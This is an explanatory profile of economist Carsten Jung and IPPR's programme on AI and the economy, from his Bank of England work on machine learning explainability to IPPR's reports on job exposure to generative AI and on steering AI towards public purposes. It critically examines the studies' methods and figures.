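# Carsten Jung and the development of IPPR's AI and economics programme

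## From the Bank of England to IPPR's first AI report, up to 2023

Carsten Jung is an economist who leads work on economic policy and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank in London. Since October 2023 he and a small group of colleagues have published a series of reports on how AI may change British jobs, businesses and public services, and on what government should do about it. Much of this work concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. Jung and his colleagues repeatedly argue that markets left alone will not put the technology to the uses society most needs, and that governments should therefore steer it. In 2026 IPPR named this position "AI directionism".

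IPPR is a registered charity, founded in 1988, that describes itself as progressive. It has no formal tie to the Labour Party but has long had close links with people in it. New Statesman staff, writing in the magazine's weekly digest of policy papers, *The Research Brief*, recalled IPPR's early association with the reformers around Tony Blair and its more radical proposals during Jeremy Corbyn's leadership, and now placed it loosely on Labour's "soft left". IPPR counts among its successes an early case for the minimum wage, which a Labour government introduced in 1999, and a proposal for a windfall tax on energy companies, which a Conservative government adopted in 2022. Labour has governed since July 2024, and *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?* (Rodgers, 2026) traced which Labour figures had joined the new prime minister's staff that September. IPPR's closeness to Labour gets its authors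 a hearing, but it doesn't show that ministers follow their recommendations.

Before joining IPPR, Jung worked on fiscal policy at the International Monetary Fund and then spent six years at the Bank of England, according to IPPR's profile page *Carsten Jung*. At the Bank he covered international macroeconomics, financial regulation, the financial risks of climate change and the regulation of AI in finance. In October 2023 he was a senior economist at IPPR. By January 2025, when he responded to ministers' plans in IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), he was its head of AI. The speaker list for IPPR's *Private roundtable* on AI innovation also lists him as head of macroeconomics. In 2026 he became interim associate director for economic policy and AI, in charge of the economy team. He also lectures in economics at the University of Bayreuth in Germany. Besides his work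 on AI, he published in 2026 on the fiscal rules, the autumn budget and the energy shock from the Iran war.

### Machine learning at the Bank

Jung's first published work on AI dealt with the difficulty of explaining machine learning models' decisions, a narrower question than jobs or growth. These models find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and some are so complex that nobody can readily say why they produced a given answer. A bank that uses such a "black box" to turn down a mortgage application may have trouble telling the applicant why.

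In May 2019 Jung was the lead on AI at the Bank's Fintech Hub, its unit for new financial technology. That month he and Karen Croxson and Philippe Bracke of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, wrote the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019). They described two ways for a lender to make its model's decisions explainable. It can build a simpler model from the start and accept less accurate predictions, or it can keep the complex model and run a second algorithm to work out what drove each result. The second option takes extra effort and may give only a rough picture. They argued for "sufficient interpretability", meaning that the right amount of explanation depends on the decision and on who is asking. A rejected borrower wants the main reasons and some idea of what to change. The manager responsible for the model needs to know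 far more, while a critically ill patient may care only that the diagnosis is right.

*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank staff working paper that Jung co-wrote, tried the second route on real loans. The researchers trained a model to predict default using data on 6 million UK mortgages, then applied a method called Quantitative Input Influence. The method changes the model's inputs and measures how the prediction changes, without examining the model's inner workings. It then gives each input a Shapley value, its average contribution across all possible combinations of the other inputs.

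In an invented example, the model puts the risk of default on a typical loan at 2 per cent. One borrower's high loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home) raises that to 5 per cent on its own, the interest rate raises it to 3 per cent on its own, and the two together raise it to 8 per cent. The loan-to-value ratio adds 3 percentage points if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4 points. The interest rate adds 1 point if first and 3 if second, so its Shapley value is 2 points. The two values add up to the full 6-point rise. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added.

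Bracke and colleagues found that the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate were among the main drivers of default, in line with earlier economic research. But the explanations differed a good deal between loans, so the team grouped loans with similar explanations. They also ran simulations on data the model had never seen. On the Bank's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) explained that a simple linear model can be extended to an interest rate of, say, 10 per cent by continuing its line, while a machine learning model's behaviour in new conditions is unknown until someone tests it. They reported that the complex model and a simple one had mostly the same key drivers overall, and concluded that any account of how the complex one works would remain approximate.

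Later work at the Bank gives more reason for that caution. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, tested four popular explanation methods, one of them based on Shapley values, on artificial data for which they knew the true importance of every input. The methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly when the inputs were independent, but when the inputs were mildly correlated, with a typical correlation of about 0.2, median agreement with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). Agreement was negative in some of the 500 runs. Mortgage data are full of correlated inputs, such as the size of a loan and its monthly repayment. Cickovic and Serafino did not re-examine the 2019 model, and its main drivers agree with other research, but their result is a reason to distrust the finer ordering that any such method produces.

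Jung also co-wrote the Bank of England's survey report *Machine learning in UK financial services* that year (2019), with one colleague from the Bank and three from the FCA. The two regulators sent questionnaires to 287 firms and received 106 responses. Two thirds of respondents already used machine learning in live business, most commonly to detect fraud and money laundering and to deal with customers. The median firm used it in two business areas and expected its number of applications to more than double within three years. Firms named old IT systems and poor data as bigger obstacles than regulation, and thought machine learning would amplify existing risks more than create new ones.

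Those figures probably overstate adoption across the industry. The sample leaned towards large firms, and the authors suspected that some firms without machine learning had not replied. Among firms regulated only by the FCA, 28 per cent responded. The survey also shows that regulators then learned about AI in the firms they oversaw by asking them and relying on their answers. Four years later, Jung was proposing that regulators should be able to examine firms' use of AI for themselves.

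### The people behind the programme

His co-author on that proposal was Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, a computer scientist who had moved towards social science. IPPR's profile page *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan* lists a master's degree in computational social science from the University of Chicago and half a doctorate in computer science at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. He left the doctorate to work full time on the social effects of AI. He has published at ACL, a leading venue for research on how computers process human language. He was a senior research fellow at IPPR and wrote its first two AI reports with Jung. He has since become AI and tech lead at the Autonomy Institute, another think tank, and began a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in September 2025, according to its page *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan*.

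Three others appear later. Roa Powell, who now co-leads the AI programme, previously worked on AI policy with the Alan Turing Institute and UNESCO, according to IPPR's profile page *Roa Powell*. Joseph Evans, who has a degree in history, leads IPPR's work on shifting economic power towards workers and citizens, according to IPPR's profile page *Joseph Evans*. Nayana Prakash wrote *Locked in*, IPPR's November 2026 report on digital sovereignty, with Powell and Jung. Chatham House, the international affairs institute, has had a research fellow of the same name who specialises in technology governance.

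### The October 2023 report

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) published *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* on 25 October 2023, a week before Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They argued that the summit's agenda was too narrow. The government wanted to discuss dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accepted those dangers but also wanted governments to decide what AI should be used for. They counted the failure to use it for public benefit as a harm, alongside job losses and rising inequality.

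The authors gave several reasons in the report why the market would not find these uses unaided. Companies build what is profitable, and a dominant company may earn more by cutting costs or protecting its position than by making something of wide public benefit. Tax systems also favour automation over employing people, a point the authors took from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Some useful products also depend on infrastructure that no single company has reason to build. For example, a business might profitably build tools for preventive medicine on top of a public digital health system, but somebody has to build that system first.

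The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the report's figures describe older digital markets, such as Google's share of more than 90 per cent of UK search advertising, or Amazon's 45 per cent cut of its American sellers' revenue. These figures show that technology companies can gain and use market power, but not which valuable uses of AI were going unbuilt, or how many. The authors presented their table of desirable uses, from managing power grids to personalised teaching, as a thought experiment, and it was not until 2025 that they studied what AI companies were actually working on.

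Jung and Srinivasa Desikan used green industrial policy as a model of how to steer a technology. Britain supports renewable power through "contracts for difference", which guarantee a generator a fixed price for its electricity. The generator receives the difference when the market price is lower and pays it back when the market price is higher. Investors can then build wind farms they might otherwise have judged too risky. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggested similar incentives for AI, for example to companies whose systems help to roll out clean transport. They cited the US Inflation Reduction Act and the EU's Green Deal Industrial Plan as proof that governments can direct private investment.

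The comparison works better for the principle than for the mechanism. A contract for difference pays for megawatt-hours, which a meter can count, and people broadly agree on what clean electricity is. Public value has no such measure, so an official who subsidises "AI for better health" has to judge whether a product helped patients, and companies will have a strong incentive to relabel what they were going to sell anyway. The report acknowledged that somebody must first choose the goals, and proposed leaving that to elected politicians and citizens' assemblies. It also drew on a finding by the economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik that enabling infrastructure can do more for industrial policy than subsidies, which may be the more useful lesson for AI. On that basis, it suggested a publicly run data service, a sort of "BBC for data".

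Besides incentives, they wanted regulators to identify "systemically important AI infrastructure", much as financial regulators identify banks whose failure would endanger the wider financial system. A system would qualify if it strongly met one of five tests, or partly met several: the size of the model, its capability, its role in significant decisions, its number of users and the sensitivity of its training data. A new Advanced AI Monitoring Hub would oversee these systems. It would examine how companies trained and tested their models and, through a secure data connection, query records of how customers used them. The hub would pass its findings to existing regulators such as the Bank, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They thought the CMA lacked the technical staff and some of the legal powers to keep AI markets open. Regulators would also rehearse emergencies,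 such as the failure of a system that much of the economy relies on.

Jung's years at the Bank are easy to recognise in this proposal. Financial supervisors already hold detailed records on individual mortgages and run stress tests, and the Bank and the FCA had piloted direct data connections of this kind. In its press release, *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history*, IPPR presented the hub as more ambitious and better resourced than the AI Safety Institute that the government was planning. The data connection was the most original part of the proposal and the hardest to carry over from finance. A mortgage record has a few dozen standard fields, whereas records of chatbot use contain whatever people typed, including medical worries and company secrets. The authors asked for secure access without setting out what a supervisor could read or how to protect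 the people concerned.

### Exposure, augmentation and displacement

One of the goals Jung and Srinivasa Desikan set for policy was for AI to improve people's jobs instead of replacing them. They gave nursing as an example, suggesting that AI could take over much of the record-keeping and medication scheduling and leave nurses more time for patients. The example also helps explain three terms that IPPR's later work depends on.

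Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a person could do at least 50 per cent faster with generative AI. Suppose a nurse's job has ten tasks, and AI would speed up three of them by at least that much: updating records, drawing up medication schedules and writing handover notes. The job's exposure is then 30 per cent. This does not mean that AI could do 30 per cent of the job alone, or that 30 per cent of nurses are about to lose their jobs.

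The hospital could keep its nurses and have them spend the saved hours at the bedside, providing more or better care, which is augmentation, or it could provide the same care with fewer nurses, which is displacement. Exposure is 30 per cent in both cases because it measures what the technology could speed up, not what an employer does with the saved time. This is why IPPR's next study, *Transformed by AI* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2024), gave a wide range of outcomes, from no job losses to as many as eight million.

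## The 2024 study of jobs exposed to generative AI

IPPR published *Transformed by AI* in March 2024, and both IPPR and the press have since repeated its figure of eight million jobs. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan first estimated how much of Britain's work generative AI could speed up, then made assumptions about what employers would do with the time saved. The eight million figure comes from the second step, which has much less evidence behind it than the first.

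### Asking GPT-4 about 22,000 tasks

The study took lists of the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, an American database, and matched its occupations to those in the UK's Labour Force Survey. This assumes that a British secretary does much the same things as an American one. For each of 22,000 tasks, the study asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to answer yes or no to whether a person in that occupation could do it at least 50 per cent faster with GPT-4 or something similar. An occupation's exposure was the share of its tasks that received a yes, and the study weighted these shares by hours worked to get national figures.

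The study considered two kinds of generative AI. "Here-and-now AI" was already widely available, while "integrated AI" was the same technology connected to an organisation's data and software and able to carry out tasks such as placing orders. Neither would help a carpenter fit a window, but a marketing director could forecast sales faster with either. A teacher writing reports on pupils would need integrated AI, because the system would have to use the school's records.

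For integrated AI, the authors also told GPT-4 to answer no if a task involved authority, a lot of empathy or high stakes, or if an employer would first have to reorganise the work substantially. They reasonably wanted to leave out uses that society would not yet accept. But this means their instructions partly explain the low exposure of caring and teaching tasks, which they later cite as a reason to expand such work.

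The researchers scored a sample of tasks themselves to check GPT-4's answers. They agreed with it on 87 per cent of tasks for here-and-now AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. The first figure offers limited reassurance, because a model that answered no every time would have agreed with them on 89 per cent of tasks if they marked only about 11 per cent of the sample as exposed, in line with the national result. The appendix also gives a correlation of 0.8 for a sample of 250 tasks. Two sets of yes-or-no answers that agree 76 per cent of the time cannot have a correlation above about 0.61, so the 0.8 must come from a different comparison or be a mistake.

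The choice of model matters more than either figure shows. For *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI models to rate the same tasks in British jobs, and they have since updated the paper with data from 2026. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 on their exposure index ran from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on the model. The models agreed much better on which jobs were more exposed than others. Raising the required time saving from 25 to 50 per cent cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29 to 4 per cent but barely changed the ranking. Although their index differs from IPPR's in several details, these results imply that IPPR's ranking of occupations is probably sound, but that its totals could have been very different with another model.

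### Which workers are most exposed

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that here-and-now AI could speed up 11 per cent of tasks, measured by hours worked, and that integrated AI could speed up 59 per cent. Repetitive cognitive work, such as managing a database, was most exposed to here-and-now AI, at 19 per cent. With integrated AI, exposure reached 78 per cent for organisational tasks such as scheduling and 72 per cent for non-repetitive analysis. It rose from 5 to 40 per cent for interpersonal tasks and from zero to 10 per cent for manual tasks.

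Personal assistants and secretaries were the most exposed occupation in the here-and-now case, at 69 per cent, just ahead of human resources administrators. Researchers, marketing staff, writers and translators followed at 65 per cent. Women were more exposed because they hold more of the secretarial and administrative jobs. Jobs that require less experience were on average 16 percentage points more exposed than those one level up. Few high earners were much affected. In the integrated AI case, exposure was fairly even across pay levels and extended to barristers and financial managers.

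Henseke and colleagues also found that office and professional work was most exposed and manual work least exposed, but they found no gap between men and women. They ranked workers in their twenties as less exposed than those in their thirties, forties and fifties. Their index mixes the two kinds of AI, so their result does not directly contradict IPPR's finding about women and here-and-now AI. But it suggests that IPPR's finding may not last as firms connect AI to their own systems.

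### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

The authors next set out three scenarios for each kind of AI. All of them assume that employers use AI wherever they can.

| Scenario | Here-and-now AI: jobs lost | Here-and-now AI: extra output | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 0 | £92bn (4% of GDP) | 0 | £305bn (13.4%) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1%) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3%) |
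| Displacement only | 1.5 million | £0 | 7.9 million | £0 |

The displacement-only case also assumes that workers who lose their jobs find no other work. The central case treats occupations with more than 40 per cent exposure as displaced and the rest as augmented.

A footnote and the appendix suggest that "displaced" means employers keep output constant and cut only the labour they no longer need, not that the whole occupation disappears. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours per occupation, and that "50 per cent faster" means a task takes half the time. In the first, with 35 per cent exposure, AI speeds up 1,400 hours of work and saves 700, which go into extra output, so everyone keeps their job. In the second, with 45 per cent exposure, AI speeds up 1,800 hours and saves 900. Output stays the same, so 22.5 full-time jobs are lost. If "50 per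 cent faster" instead means working at one and a half times the speed, AI saves a third of the time and 15 jobs are lost in the second occupation. IPPR published no formula that shows which meaning it used.

The totals support the milder reading, that highly exposed jobs will not necessarily disappear. The study describes two thirds of jobs as highly exposed to integrated AI. If all of those vanished, Britain would lose more than 20 million jobs, compared with the study's figure of 7.9 million.

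The 40 per cent threshold is hard to defend. Under it, an occupation with 39 per cent exposure loses no workers, while one with 41 per cent loses about a fifth of its workers. Employers don't behave like that, and the study gives no reason for choosing 40 per cent.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The other rows imply a GDP of about £2.28 trillion, which makes £64bn 2.8 per cent of GDP, not 3.1. The central case for integrated AI has a bigger problem. If "highly exposed" means above 40 per cent, as it does elsewhere in the study, the remaining third of jobs must account for less than a quarter of all exposed work. The rest would be in displaced occupations, so the central case should show about 6 million job losses, not 4.4 million.

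### How a scenario became an estimate

The study's scenarios differ in their assumptions about demand. Workers stay if customers want more or better output, but some go if customers want only the same amount as before. The calculations do not simulate any policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a regulation. In the table's central case for integrated AI, job losses are 56 per cent of their maximum and extra output is 47 per cent of its maximum. For here-and-now AI, the shares are 36 and 70 per cent. Each pair adds up to roughly 100 per cent, as one would expect if a fixed saving of labour were divided between the two uses.

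Policy could affect demand, and the study argues that it should. But the study cannot show how far any policy would move the economy from one scenario to another. It also notes that even the best case may be limited by how much copywriting people want to buy.

The authors wrote that the scenarios were not predictions, and called the displacement-only case "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". IPPR's press office put that case in the headline of *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), which added "unless government acts" and warned that the worst case was a real possibility if companies were left to themselves. Anghel (2024), in *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K.*, went further and reported that the researchers estimated AI would wipe out eight million jobs without a change of policy. The trade site Verdict printed much the same claim, but Landi (2024),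 in *Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says*, called it a worst case.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology dismissed the research as "hugely speculative" and pointed to other reports that predicted many new jobs. That was a fair description of the scenarios, though IPPR had said nearly as much itself. The department did not address the estimates of exposure.

IPPR has since used the eight million figure in different ways. In January 2025, when IPPR was welcoming the government's AI plan, Jung told the press that AI could lead either to eight million job losses and no growth or to no job losses and growth of up to £306bn, leaving out everything in between. By May 2026 IPPR was presenting the scenario as an estimate, writing in a press release for a report by Joseph Evans on workers' rights that it "estimates that up to eight million UK jobs could eventually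 be displaced" (IPPR 2026). Roa Powell was more careful that year in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, describing a set of scenarios that ranged from eight million jobs lost to none.

### Whether new jobs would appear

The displacement case depends on displaced workers finding no other work. The sceptics whom Jung and Srinivasa Desikan discuss think this very unlikely. Torsten Bell had pointed out that forecasts of mass technological unemployment had failed for 14 years, that employers had many unfilled vacancies and that more women were in work than before. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that around 60 per cent of jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940. Autor sees AI as a tool that will extend people's expertise and create demand for services nobody has yet thought of.

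The study acknowledged that AI had not so far had a significant effect on employment, but argued that this change would come faster than earlier ones, that some past transitions had gone badly, and that workers may lack the skills for the new jobs. To show the difference in speed, it compared the 120 years that steam engines took to spread with the two months in which ChatGPT reached 100 million users. This comparison is weak because adopting steam engines meant rebuilding whole industries, while using ChatGPT only required opening a free account. The study's historical example of a bad transition is better. When textile production moved from homes into factories, many women lost their work, and women's share of employment did not return to its late 18th-century peak until the 1980s. New jobs did appear over that time, but not ones that helped those women.

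To estimate where displaced workers might go, the study compared the wording of task descriptions and matched each displaced occupation to similar, less exposed ones at about the same level of seniority. Some elementary administrative jobs would receive newcomers equal to more than 75 per cent of their existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent. Without extra demand for this work, pay would fall or people would have to share the hours. The method does not consider whether displaced workers could meet the entry requirements of their new occupations. Its list of receiving occupations includes barristers and judges, and experience of similar paperwork does not qualify someone for those jobs.

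The main rival British estimate came eight months later, in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024). Its researchers calculated that AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equal to the work of 6 million people, a starting point similar to IPPR's 7.9 million. They then used past rates of job-shedding to estimate how much of the saved time employers would turn into job cuts, and arrived at 1 to 3 million jobs over several decades. Losses would peak at between 60,000 and 275,000 a year, compared with the 450,000 jobs Britain already lost in an average year. Because displaced workers would find new jobs, AI would add at most a few hundred thousand to unemployment.

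The Tony Blair Institute's method is a more useful way to estimate effects on employment from exposure, because it accounts for time and for people finding other work. But it depends on employers treating AI as they treated earlier technologies, which Jung and Srinivasa Desikan doubted. The institute also left out AI with general human-level ability because it thought such AI was probably decades away. That assumption looks much less safe at the end of 2026.

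### The job-centric industrial strategy

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted government to push employers towards augmentation and called their package a "job-centric industrial strategy". To protect existing jobs, it would remove tax advantages for automation and perhaps subsidise augmentation. To create new ones, it would support work that AI affects less. It would also support retraining and help smaller firms adopt AI. If demand for labour fell anyway, government could encourage shorter working hours, tax the gains from AI and extend social security, possibly as far as a universal basic income. A new central institution would coordinate these policies.

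The study proposed green industry as one source of new jobs because it involves more manual work. It cited an official projection of up to 725,000 such jobs by 2030, but acknowledged that this would not be enough if AI became deeply integrated. It also proposed expanding social care and mental health services, which have unfilled vacancies and low pay.

The study's most distinctive proposal was to "ringfence" certain tasks, such as therapy, judicial decisions, medical diagnosis and some creative work, so that a person must stay involved even where AI could do the work. A doctor could still use AI to analyse a scan but would make the final judgment and explain it to the patient. Employers, unions and government would agree which tasks to ringfence, and a public body might track the effects and help to revise the list.

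Some of the study's reasons for ringfencing will last longer than others. People may always want a human judge, because they can hold a judge to account. But the study also argued that some tasks needed flexibility or ethical understanding beyond AI's current abilities, and that argument weakens as the models improve. Ringfencing also has a cost, because services that still need people become more expensive relative to everything else. The study predicted that these services would take a growing share of the economy, and presented this as a welcome source of employment. In health and education, though, taxpayers would pay much of the bill, which the study did not estimate. It left the detail of each policy to future work.

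### The British labour market since 2024

Nothing on the scale of the central scenario has happened so far. Egan (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Generative AI*, a January post on the Bank of England's staff blog, and found little effect on total employment. In one official survey, 23 per cent of firms used AI and 4 per cent of those had cut staff because of it, or about 1 per cent of all firms. New online vacancies in the most exposed occupations had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. Egan warned that these occupations may simply suffer more in a slowdown.

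Studies of individual firms give stronger evidence. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London analysed 75 million periods of employment and found that the most exposed British firms had cut employment by 4.5 per cent 18 months after ChatGPT's release (British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*). Almost all of the cuts fell on junior staff, according to Egan, which fits IPPR's warning about entry-level work. But the effects were largest in well-paid occupations, whereas IPPR had expected low and middle earners to be affected first. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later studied 39 countries and found that job postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many exposed tasks. They also found that equally exposed jobs can fare differently depending on which tasks AI takes over (King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine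 impact of AI on jobs* (2026)), a difference that a single 40 per cent threshold cannot capture.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in vacancies, because jobs that suit AI also tend to suit working from home. When Henseke and colleagues allowed for this, the link between exposure to AI and fewer British vacancies disappeared. Openings for young people were also declining well before ChatGPT. In *If Taxpayers Fund Workplace AI, who will Train the Next Generation?* (Political Quarterly), Giray Gozgor notes that the number of people aged 16 to 24 starting the most basic apprenticeships in England fell from about 179,000 in 2014/15 to 48,000 in 2024/25.

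The latest national figures are weak, but AI is not clearly the cause. Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, while unemployment eased to 4.6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back*. Smaller businesses, which have generally been slower to adopt AI, accounted for most of the drop in vacancies. In the survey that IPPR published in May 2026, however, one in 25 workers said they had already lost a job because of AI. People who lose a job can't always tell why, but employers also have reasons not to blame AI in public, so the actual number of losses may lie between what workers and employers report.

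These data mostly describe the effects of older systems. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, and agents that browse the web, send emails and edit files now do much of what IPPR meant by integrated AI. Powell cites evaluations in which AI matched or beat a person 71 per cent of the time on tasks that take a full working day. The 11 per cent figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what widely available AI can speed up, and even 59 per cent may be too low, since the study covered only a system at GPT-4's level.

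## Steering AI towards public purposes, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Jung turned from how many jobs AI might affect to what people should use it for. This was prompted by the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government and ministers launched on 13 January. The plan aimed to remove obstacles to adopting AI and promised large investments in computing. In IPPR's response, Jung welcomed the investment, particularly the idea of running public AI on public computers, which he thought would help people trust it. But he objected to a "scattergun approach" and wanted the government to concentrate AI on its missions, the five broad goals it had set for itself, which included better health and clean energy. He added that this would take big changes in how government runs technology policy.

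### The new politics of AI

Less than a month later, just before an international AI summit in Paris, Jung (2025) set out the full argument in *The new politics of AI*. He saw two kinds of AI policy so far. "Accelerationism", in which he included the Action Plan, makes AI better, cheaper and easier to adopt, with little preference for how it is used. "AI safety-ism" tries to prevent clearly defined harms through testing or through laws such as the EU's AI Act. He proposed adding "directionism", in which governments use funding, purchasing and access to public infrastructure to reward products that help with problems society has chosen to tackle.

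Jung compared AI to the car. Western cities were rebuilt around cars from the 1920s, and in Los Angeles new highways broke up neighbourhoods and helped to move shops to the suburbs. Planners recognised the damage to the inner-city poor only in the 1960s, after the roads were built. Safer and cheaper cars would not have prevented this damage, which is why Jung thought that making AI safe and speeding up its adoption were not enough.

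To show the urgency, Jung wrote that generative AI could significantly transform as much as 70 per cent of knowledge-work tasks, such as analysis, planning and administration. The figure came from the 2024 study *Transformed by AI* and applies only to integrated AI. It is hard to reconcile with the study's total of 59 per cent of all tasks. Knowledge work makes up about half of all tasks, so it would contribute 35 percentage points. The other half is interpersonal and manual work. The study found at most 40 per cent of this work exposed, so it could add no more than 20 points. The total would then be 55 per cent at most, though rounding may explain some of the gap. In *Revealed* (2025), its press release for Jung's paper, IPPR wrote of tasks that AI could transform "or replace", but the study measured how much AI could speed up tasks, not whether it could replace them.

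IPPR also said in the press release that one million people in the UK have AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It counted about 930,000 users on the app Character.AI and thought Replika might have a similar number. If few people use both, the total is closer to two million. IPPR gave no source for either figure and did not define a user, so the one million figure is rough at best.

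Jung saw AI companions as a good example of the questions that safety testing leaves open. Testers may detect a chatbot that encourages suicide, but they cannot determine how much of their social lives people want to spend with machines, or whether companies should profit from making these products addictive. He recommended slowing the rollout of companions, testing them with real users and adjusting the rules. However, he did not name a body that could make a company slow down. He also chose ChatGPT as his model of a gradual release, although his own 2024 study had used it to show how fast AI spreads.

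Jung reserved missions for problems where society had a clear goal and markets were failing to reach it. He thought existing regulators could handle AI in finance, and that customer service chatbots needed no mission. He wanted politicians to set goals as specific as cutting childhood obesity by 25 per cent by 2035. He also wanted citizens' assemblies and polling to inform decisions about newer products, but acknowledged that the public has limited time for such detail and that it is hard to choose between conflicting goals through these exercises.

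### A database of British AI firms

Jung's main example of market failure was preventing illness. The October 2023 report contained little evidence of which valuable uses of AI were not being developed. In *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) tried to supply it by looking for "deployment gaps", socially valuable uses of AI that few firms are working on.

The researchers started from WAIfinder, a directory of British AI organisations kept by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and added 63 firms, including Palantir and IBM. Because the directory held little beyond locations and brief descriptions, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to collect information about each firm from the web, and language models to sort it by attributes such as sector, type of customer and public funding. They used GPT-4 to assess how specific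 each firm's product was. They then used a model to summarise each business in one sentence and grouped these sentences into categories such as drug discovery, with some adjustment by hand.

They reported 3,256 firms, but their appendix gives 3,334 organisations, 3,150 of them still in business, without explaining the difference. How they checked the results matters more than this discrepancy. They compared the AI's summaries with its sources for 50 firms, under 2 per cent of the total, and found the summaries accurate. They reported no check of GPT-4's judgments about which products were specific, although their main finding depends on those judgments. They called the results "indicative and experimental".

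A firm counted as specific if it solved a narrowly defined problem in a single sector, for example by detecting damp in homes. Only 15 per cent did. The other 85 per cent offered general improvements, such as better analytics or customer service, or helped other businesses adopt AI. IPPR's press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025), described this 85 per cent as focusing on neither specific problems nor specific sectors. That is wrong, because the group includes firms that sell a general product, such as data analysis, to one sector, such as hospitals. The published breakdown also has no category for firms that solve one narrow problem, such as spotting forged documents, in many sectors.

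For health, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan looked at 200 firms that specialised in the sector:

| What the firm offers | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 48 | 24% |
| Drug discovery and development | 32 | 16% |
| Treatment of existing conditions | 24 | 12% |
| Operational efficiency | 24 | 12% |
| Prevention | 24 | 12% |
| Remote monitoring | 18 | 9% |
| Surgery and other procedures | 12 | 6% |
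| Mental health treatment | 10 | 5% |
| Patient engagement and access to care | 8 | 4% |
| Community health systems | 0 | 0% |

The paper stated that about two thirds of firms worked on better diagnosis, drugs and treatment, but those three rows of its table add up to only 52 per cent, or 63 per cent with surgery and mental health treatment. Clinical uses still far outnumber preventive ones, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as prevention. The paper gave Kheiron, whose software looks for breast cancer in mammograms, as an example of better diagnosis, whereas public health doctors usually count screening as prevention.

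Their other case study, transport, has a similar problem. They judged only 9 per cent of 211 firms to be clearly in line with the government's aims of wider access and lower emissions. That share is too small to include all 29 firms working on operational efficiency, whose products include ways to save fuel.

About 22 per cent of the firms had received public money. The authors thought this money was being given out without enough strategic direction, but their data suggest that the government already favoured specialists. About a quarter of firms that focused on one sector had received public funding, compared with 8 per cent of those with a very broad focus.

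### What a count of firms leaves out

IPPR's press release went well beyond these results, stating that most of the firms were "not directly contributing towards the public good" and describing the 15 per cent as firms that solve societal problems. But GPT-4 had classified products by how specific they were, not by whether they did any good. A tool for pricing luxury watches is specific, while a transcription tool that saves a family doctor an hour a day may count as general. About a quarter of the firms in the database targeted government customers, so many of the general products may have been meant for public services.

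Jung and Srinivasa Desikan were more careful, acknowledging that a general technology can transform an economy slowly, as electricity did. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and much more once they had rearranged their machines around the flow of work. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan still expected narrow products to have larger effects sooner, and cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. One success is weak evidence for this, and the same report includes evidence against it. The financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT with its own data, but GPT-4, a much larger general model, generally beat it at financial tasks.

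A count also gives every firm the same weight, so Isomorphic Labs, which uses AlphaFold to design drugs, counts for as much as a start-up with two employees. It leaves out organisations that only use AI, such as a hospital that adopts ChatGPT. The researchers collected some financial information on the firms but did not use it to weight their results. Revenue, users or patients treated would be better measures of value.

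The finding on prevention is more persuasive than the 85 per cent figure, because the health categories at least describe what products are for. There is also good economic reason to expect a gap, since a company that keeps people healthy saves the National Health Service (NHS) money but usually cannot collect a share of the saving. Even so, 24 firms could be enough if one of them has a product that works and the NHS buys it.

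### Tracking AI and paying for results

The authors' first request was for better data. They proposed an AI tracking unit, working across several departments, to monitor what organisations use AI for and to prepare scenarios for jobs. Existing official surveys covered sectors and technologies but not the problems firms were trying to solve. The unit would be useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the programme, because its findings could also show that a supposed gap does not exist.

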